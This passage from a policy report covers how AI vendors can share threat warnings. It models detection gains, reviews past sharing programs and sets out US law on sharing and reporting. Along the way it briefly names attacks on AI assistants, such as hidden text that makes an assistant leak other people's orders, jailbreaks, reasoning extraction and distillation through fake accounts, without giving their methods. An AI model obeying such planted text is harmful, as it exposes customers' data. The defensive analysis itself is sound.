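The criticism has merit because the task force is working on the same problems as CISA. On November 12 its members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share security information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose attacks. CISA already has a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security, and it has people who know the infrastructure companies.

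CISA may be taking part less visibly, and it still helps run Gold Eagle. But its influence was in doubt before the task force existed. In May, an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described CISA as "at the table, not in the game", and another source said it lacked resources and leadership. The White House said in November that CISA had since added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to add more than 400 others.

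The vendors can do little about this, but they should send urgent warnings directly to one another and copy in the government, so that an argument between agencies can't delay the warnings.

### How much a warning can add

A simple model shows what an exchange could achieve at best. Suppose a campaign targets four providers, and each has a 0.3 probability of detecting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so:

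probability that at least one detects it = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

A provider that relies on its own detection catches 30% of campaigns. With perfect sharing through the exchange, it would learn of 76%, a gain of 46 percentage points.

Real providers' chances aren't independent, because the providers share some blind spots. They may train filters in similar ways or look for the same warning signs. Moonshot's relay, for instance, might have gotten past similar filters at all four providers.

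Suppose half of all campaigns use a method that none of the four can detect, and each provider detects the other half with probability 0.6. Each still catches 30% overall, but now:

probability that at least one detects it = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.49

Sharing now adds only 19 points. If all four always detected exactly the same campaigns, it would add nothing.

Recruiting more companies of the same kind doesn't solve this. Going from four providers to six would raise the figure from 76% to 88% if they detected campaigns independently, but only from 49% to 50% with the blind spot. If the four providers instead recruited a cloud reseller that looks at payments rather than prompts and detects 30% of campaigns, independently of them, the figure would rise from 49% to 64%. The Forum plans to begin its expansion with other leading developers, who will be the easiest to work with, but resellers might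 improve detection more.

A warning also has to arrive before the campaign ends. Suppose a copier sends requests to all four providers at a steady rate for ten days, about as long as Moonshot's relay lasted. The table shows the share of requests to one provider that sharing would stop, averaged over all campaigns, if that provider blocks all remaining requests as soon as it is protected.

| Protected after | Requests still to come | Stopped by sharing, independent detection | Stopped by sharing, with the blind spot |
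|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 80% | 37% | 15% |
| 5 days | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| 9 days | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| More than 10 days | None | None | None |

The time in the first column runs from the first request to a working defense. If the first provider takes three days to notice the campaign, its lawyers take four to approve a warning, and the recipients take two to act, the recipients are protected after nine days, and legal approval is the longest step.

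Recipients also have to act on the warnings. If the providers in the five-day row ignored half of them, the benefit would fall from 23% to about 11%.

The model leaves out two things that could change these numbers a lot. A copier who notices a ban may change methods, which makes the warning less useful. But many attackers try their targets one after another, so if a thief reaches the invented firm a week after stealing from a rival vendor, even a slow warning could stop the whole attack.

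### What older sharing programs achieved

The US government has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. Members' computers send indicators, such as suspicious addresses, to a central server that passes them on to everyone else. This removes the delay of writing and reading messages, but most members only wanted to receive indicators. In June 2018, Homeland Security officials acknowledged that six organizations outside the federal government were contributing, while about 190 were receiving.

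The service also depended heavily on a few contributors. Homeland Security's inspector general (2024), in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. A 2020 report from the inspector general found that the indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act.

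The Forum may avoid some of these problems because it has few members and puts specialists in direct contact. One or two companies could still end up making most of the contributions, and outsiders wouldn't know.

Studies of threat feeds, the lists of indicators that companies buy or download, help test the assumption about independent detection. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of their indicators overlapped on average. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared dozens of feeds and also found that most had little in common.

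Combining such different lists adds a lot, but the small overlap may also mean that each supplier sees very little. Suppose two suppliers each list 1,000 indicators and have 40 in common. If they search independently, the second finds about 4% of what the first finds, so it probably finds about 4% of everything. Four providers that each detected 4% of campaigns would together detect only about 15%.

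An address is much easier to miss than a whole campaign, so the true figure for AI providers should be higher. The month's delay is harder to dismiss, because the Moonshot relay and OpenAI's July campaign both lasted much less than a month.

In *Helping Hands*, Bouwman and colleagues (2022) also studied a larger experiment, an exchange that more than 4,000 volunteers joined in 2020 to fight online crime related to COVID-19. It mostly collected warnings that other services had already issued, and its blocklist drifted toward ordinary fraud. At most 3.6% of the web domains on the list related to the pandemic. But existing services had already flagged only about a quarter of those domains when the exchange listed them, compared with 58% for the whole list.

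That result supports the Forum's narrow scope and Meserole's advice to Congress to favor meaningful warnings over a large number of them. It also supports the vendors' plan to cover only attacks on support assistants, since general security services already deal with ordinary fraud.

None of these studies shows that members of an exchange suffered fewer successful attacks than similar companies outside it. That would be hard to show, because companies with good security teams are more likely to join. The case for sharing still seems reasonable, but it rests only on a plausible mechanism and some evidence about coverage.

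### Measuring the exchange

The vendors should choose their metrics before the first warning goes out, so that nobody can pick flattering ones later. The most important metric is the time from when one member confirms an attack until another has a working defense. The coordinator should also record when each warning was sent, to show whether the sender or the recipient caused a delay. If protection takes 30 hours and the sender takes 24 of them to release the warning, faster software at the receiving end won't help much.

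The second measure is the share of warnings that recipients act on, and the coordinator has to calculate it carefully. Suppose the 12 vendors send 20 warnings in three months. Each goes to 11 recipients, which makes 220 deliveries:

| What happened | Deliveries |
|---|---|
| The recipient changed something, such as a block or a lookup rule | 66 |
| The warning didn't apply, for example because the recipient used different software | 110 |
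| The recipient already had a defense | 30 |
| Nobody acted, although the warning applied | 14 |

Recipients acted on 83% of the 80 deliveries that called for action. They acted on only 30% of all deliveries because many didn't call for any. The bigger problem is that half of the deliveries didn't apply to their recipients. The coordinator could fix this by asking each vendor which software it uses and sending it only the relevant warnings.

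The exchange should also track how many members contribute. If two vendors sent 15 of the 20 warnings, the exchange could collapse when one of them left, as Automated Indicator Sharing nearly did. It should track the share of false alarms too, because recipients will stop reading the warnings if that share gets too high.

Members may exaggerate their answers because they don't want to admit that they left a warning unread. The coordinator can check with an unannounced drill every three months. It could send members an indicator for a harmless test address, contact each member's assistant from that address two days later, and see which members block it. The drill takes an afternoon of work.

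Even good scores on these measures don't prove that the exchange prevented a loss. The vendors can come closest by counting the cases in which a recipient blocked an attacker it hadn't known about, and checking the recipient's logs to see whether its own systems would have raised an alert anyway. Five such cases in a year would easily justify a part-time coordinator. If there are none, and warnings regularly arrive after attacks have ended, the vendors should close the exchange and join a larger one.

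## Meeting the legal conditions for sharing

Before the invented firm sends the lamp-shop warning to rival vendors, its lawyer has to check what the law protects, what the warning reveals, and whether the firm must also report the incident to an authority. Starting on these questions on the day of an attack will delay the warning, so the firm should settle them in advance for each type of information.

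The most important US law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects much of what the firm wants to send, but it is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. A defensive measure could be a filter rule or a way of checking who owns an order, but it can't be a program that breaks into or damages the attacker's computer.

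If someone sues a company for sharing or receiving this information, the court must dismiss the case, provided the company followed the Act's rules. Three of them matter most to the firm:

- Before sharing, the firm must remove personal information that it knows identifies someone and that isn't directly related to the threat. The shoppers' names have to go, but the attacker's network address can stay.
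- If the firm shares an indicator with the government, the protection from lawsuits generally requires it to use the Department of Homeland Security's official process. An email to a friendly FBI agent may not qualify. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a company's talks with its own regulator.
- Recipients must obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on an indicator. This may give a TLP label some legal force.

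The Act doesn't create a duty to share or to act on a warning. It also leaves contracts intact, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. If the firm promised the lamp shop to keep its documents confidential, the shop could argue that even a protected warning broke that promise. The firm should add a sentence to its standard contract allowing it to share attack data after removing the shop's name.

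### Whether a jailbreak or a distillation pattern counts

Congress wrote the Act before companies sold access to large language models. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify certain things, including a security vulnerability or "a method of defeating a security control". A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. The table applies these definitions to the cases in this field, though no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

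| Information | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The address of someone testing stolen keys | Yes | It identifies an attempt at unauthorized access |
| Hidden text that makes an assistant release other people's orders | Very likely | It defeats a control on confidential data |
| A method of extracting a model's hidden reasoning | Probably | The provider keeps that information confidential |
| A pattern of fake accounts that evade bans to collect answers | Probably | Bans and identity checks are arguably security controls |
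| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Doubtful | The filter protects the public more than the system or its data |
| A paying customer who trains a rival model on ordinary answers | Doubtful | The customer may only have broken a contract |
| A shopper who lies about a broken kettle | No | This is ordinary fraud |

Distillation is hard to fit within the Act, which excludes conduct that "solely" violates consumer terms of service. A copier who buys business access breaks a business contract, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the provider would have to explain how collecting answers threatens the system's security or the confidentiality of its information. This is much easier to explain if the copier used fake identities or tried to read hidden reasoning.

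The US agencies issued their September warning about distillation as a joint Cybersecurity Advisory, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. This suggests they would treat distillation as a cybersecurity matter, though an advisory can't change a statute. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He would still add distillation explicitly, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

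The government's guidance only partly helps with jailbreaks. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) asks companies reporting an attack to include the adversarial prompt and the model's response. It also warns that the Act covers AI information only if that information meets the definition of an indicator or defensive measure, and it excludes risks to life and health from the playbook. A provider sharing a jailbreak for biological weapons should therefore rely on a contract like the Frontier Model Forum's as well as the Act.

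### What happens on December 11

The Act has already lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding law in September moved the expiry date to December 11.

A ten-year renewal has wide support. In July, the House passed a defense policy bill with a provision, section 1706, that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. On November 1, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that section, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration also favors a ten-year extension, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026) reported in February.

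The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, won't accept a long renewal without a provision that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Senate's own defense bill also failed a procedural vote in July, 50 to 46, for unrelated reasons. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so Paul will lose the chair, but only after this deadline.

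In early December, negotiators were working on another stopgap that would fund the government into late March and discussing whether to attach the defense bill, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*. As of December 5, Congress hadn't passed an extension of the Act. It attached the earlier extensions to funding bills, so another short extension seems more likely than a ten-year renewal, though a third lapse is also possible.

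The firm's warning about the December 1 lamp-shop attack would stay protected if the Act lapsed, because the Act continues to cover anything shared while it was in effect. A follow-up on December 12 might not be protected. The firm shouldn't assume that Congress would backdate a later renewal.

It is less clear how much a lapse changes what companies do. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting. That is a bigger concern for the 12 vendors than for members of an established exchange. The law firm Goodwin (2025) advises companies to check whether their contracts anticipate a lapse and to reconsider how much risk they will accept on borderline indicators. The vendors could agree now to keep sharing addresses and file hashes under their confidentiality contract during a lapse, and to have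 a lawyer review everything else.

### What competitors may tell one another

Information exchange between rivals raises antitrust concerns because they can use it to raise prices or divide up customers. An attacker's address is of little use for either purpose. The Act explicitly exempts exchanges of indicators, and help with investigating or stopping a threat, from the antitrust laws. It doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

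The firm could still have a good defense without the Act. According to the National Law Review, courts and agencies usually judge an agreement to share information by its overall effect on competition, and threat data is technical and unlikely to raise prices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) describes an older case in which the Justice Department accepted an exchange that was limited to physical and computer security and excluded prices, purchasing and future products. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed this reasoning in a 2014 policy statement. But in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so the 2014 statement would support the firm's defense but not guarantee it.

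A useful warning can easily include details that vendors aren't allowed to share. Suppose a vendor reports that a copier bought 500 accounts at a 30% discount and targeted a model due out in March. The other vendors need only the account pattern, so the coordinator should delete the discount and the release date.

Comparing customer lists is riskier. Two vendors might want to find fraudulent accounts they have in common, but exchanging complete lists would also reveal all their honest customers. Hashing the names wouldn't prevent this, because names are as easy to guess as email addresses. The vendors should compare only accounts that each has already linked to an attack.

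A joint refusal to serve someone is the most legally doubtful step. Suppose a rival developer opens fake accounts at five vendors. One vendor can share the evidence, and each of the others can decide to ban those accounts under its own terms. If all 12 agree never to sell to that developer, they may have organized a boycott, which the Act doesn't protect. Vendors may want a joint ban because a copier banned by one can move to the next, but a group that can exclude a copier can also exclude an honest competitor. Each vendor should make its own decision, record its reasons and not ask what the others will do. The coordinator can urge members to block an attacking address but shouldn't press them to drop a named customer.

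### Personal data, trade secrets and exports

The Act overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorizes, so a state privacy law shouldn't stop the firm from sending an indicator. But the Act can't override foreign law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a network address can be personal data. The GDPR recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but the firm would still have to limit what it sends and how long recipients keep it.

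Trade secrets lose their legal protection if the owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them secret. The Act preserves that protection, and any legal privilege, when a company gives indicators to the federal government. It has no such rule on privilege for sharing between companies. The vendors' contract should require confidentiality, and the firm should never forward its lawyer's analysis of the incident. The warning may also contain someone else's secrets, such as wholesale prices in the lamp supplier's document, which is another reason to send the document's hash and not the file.

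US export law covers some software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export. The rules on hacking tools largely exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Sharing an address or a description of the lookup flaw should not cause export problems, but an organization needs legal advice before it sends a working attack program, or details of how a restricted model works, to an exchange with foreign members.

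### What the government can do with a warning

Indicators that a company gives to the federal government under the Act are exempt from public-records requests, and officials have no discretion to release them. The company can also designate them as its proprietary information. It has to do this itself, and should do so in every submission.

The government can use indicators for cybersecurity, to respond to serious threats, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and trade-secret theft. It can't use them to regulate a company's "lawful activities", although they may inform new cybersecurity rules. Because this limit covers only lawful activities, the Act might not stop a regulator from using the indicator against the firm if its faulty lookup broke a data-protection law.

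These protections cover the indicator, not everything in the same email. The firm should send the address and hash through the official process and keep its account of the closed alert in a separate document.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and release their papers. When the Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006, it exempted the council from those requirements, which let companies discuss their weaknesses with officials and offer joint advice in private. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025.

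Its 2026 successor is ANCHOR-CI. A department can exempt a council from the open-meeting rules by publishing a notice, but only Congress can protect companies from lawsuits or change antitrust law, so ANCHOR-CI can't replace the 2015 Act's protections if the Act lapses. Before the firm joins a meeting, its lawyer should read the department's notice in the Federal Register and check that it covers the participants, the subject and the papers. A single company reporting an attack isn't an advisory committee, so the firm can send its warning without waiting for a meeting.

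### When a company has to report

Sharing is voluntary, but several laws require some companies to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious harm to people, property or critical infrastructure; the code includes serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days for a first report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in effect since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
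| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
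| US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Companies that a pending rule will define | A substantial cyberattack or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an attack, 24 for a payment | CISA | Not yet binding |

The last law depends on a rule that CISA was supposed to finish by October 2025. The White House has been reviewing the rule since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

The triggers for reporting differ. A provider that follows the EU code would have five days to make a first report if a thief copied a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. California's definition would cover the theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

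None of the three AI laws requires the invented firm to report the lamp-shop incident, because the firm doesn't develop a large model. Data-protection law is much more likely to apply. If the stolen orders include European shoppers, the firm has to tell the shops without undue delay. The kettle shop then has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm called the shop at 14:00 on December 1, so the shop's deadline was 14:00 on December 4. Many US states require notice only when names leak together with something like a Social Security or card number, and these records contained neither. The shops' contracts may set shorter deadlines than any of these laws.

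### Whether duties to report discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less with one another if doing so could trigger a report to a regulator. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, also named uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The White House task force has discussed easing companies' fear of legal consequences but hasn't adopted a rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

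This worry is sensible for a duty that covers every near miss, but it is a weak objection to the AI laws in the table, which mostly apply to death, major damage or serious breaches. Daniel's experience also suggests that established members keep sharing when their legal protection is uncertain, though a new duty might affect them differently.

Critics of voluntary disclosure can point to two cases. OpenAI's first notice about the Hugging Face intrusion left out four other services its agents had used. The providers with the encrypted-reasoning flaw didn't publicly describe it until researchers did. A mandatory report might have been fuller in the first case if OpenAI had been required to list the other systems its agents reached. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner, because these deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident.

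The better solution is a narrow reporting duty that depends on what happened, whether or not the company warned anyone. A company would then gain nothing by staying out of an exchange. The first report should be short and allow corrections, so that engineers can keep working on the repair. Regulators should be barred from punishing a company based on the warning alone, but free to investigate the incident. The 2015 Act already does some of this for indicators, which is a good reason to renew it.

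### What the firm should do with each item

| Item or decision | May share | Must report | Needs advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's address and document's hash | With the vendors and Homeland Security, at once | No | If the 2015 Act has lapsed |
| The 1,200 order records | Each shop gets only its own | To the affected shops; they may have to tell regulators and shoppers | Which states' and countries' laws apply |
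| Hidden text and secret phrase | Original with the model provider and supplier; a harmless test with the vendors | No | If the document contains the supplier's secrets |
| The lookup flaw | With the vendors, after the repair | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | If the flaw may have broken a law |
| Full conversation logs | Only the parts the provider needs, without shoppers' data | If a court or regulator orders it | What the shops' contracts allow |
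| The closed alert and the lost hour | With the public, after legal review | If a shop's contract or a regulator asks for the cause | Risk of lawsuits |
| Whether to stop serving a suspected attacker | Evidence only; each vendor decides alone | No | Before any joint decision |
| The incident as an AI safety event | With CISA, voluntarily | Not under the three AI laws | If the firm starts training large models |
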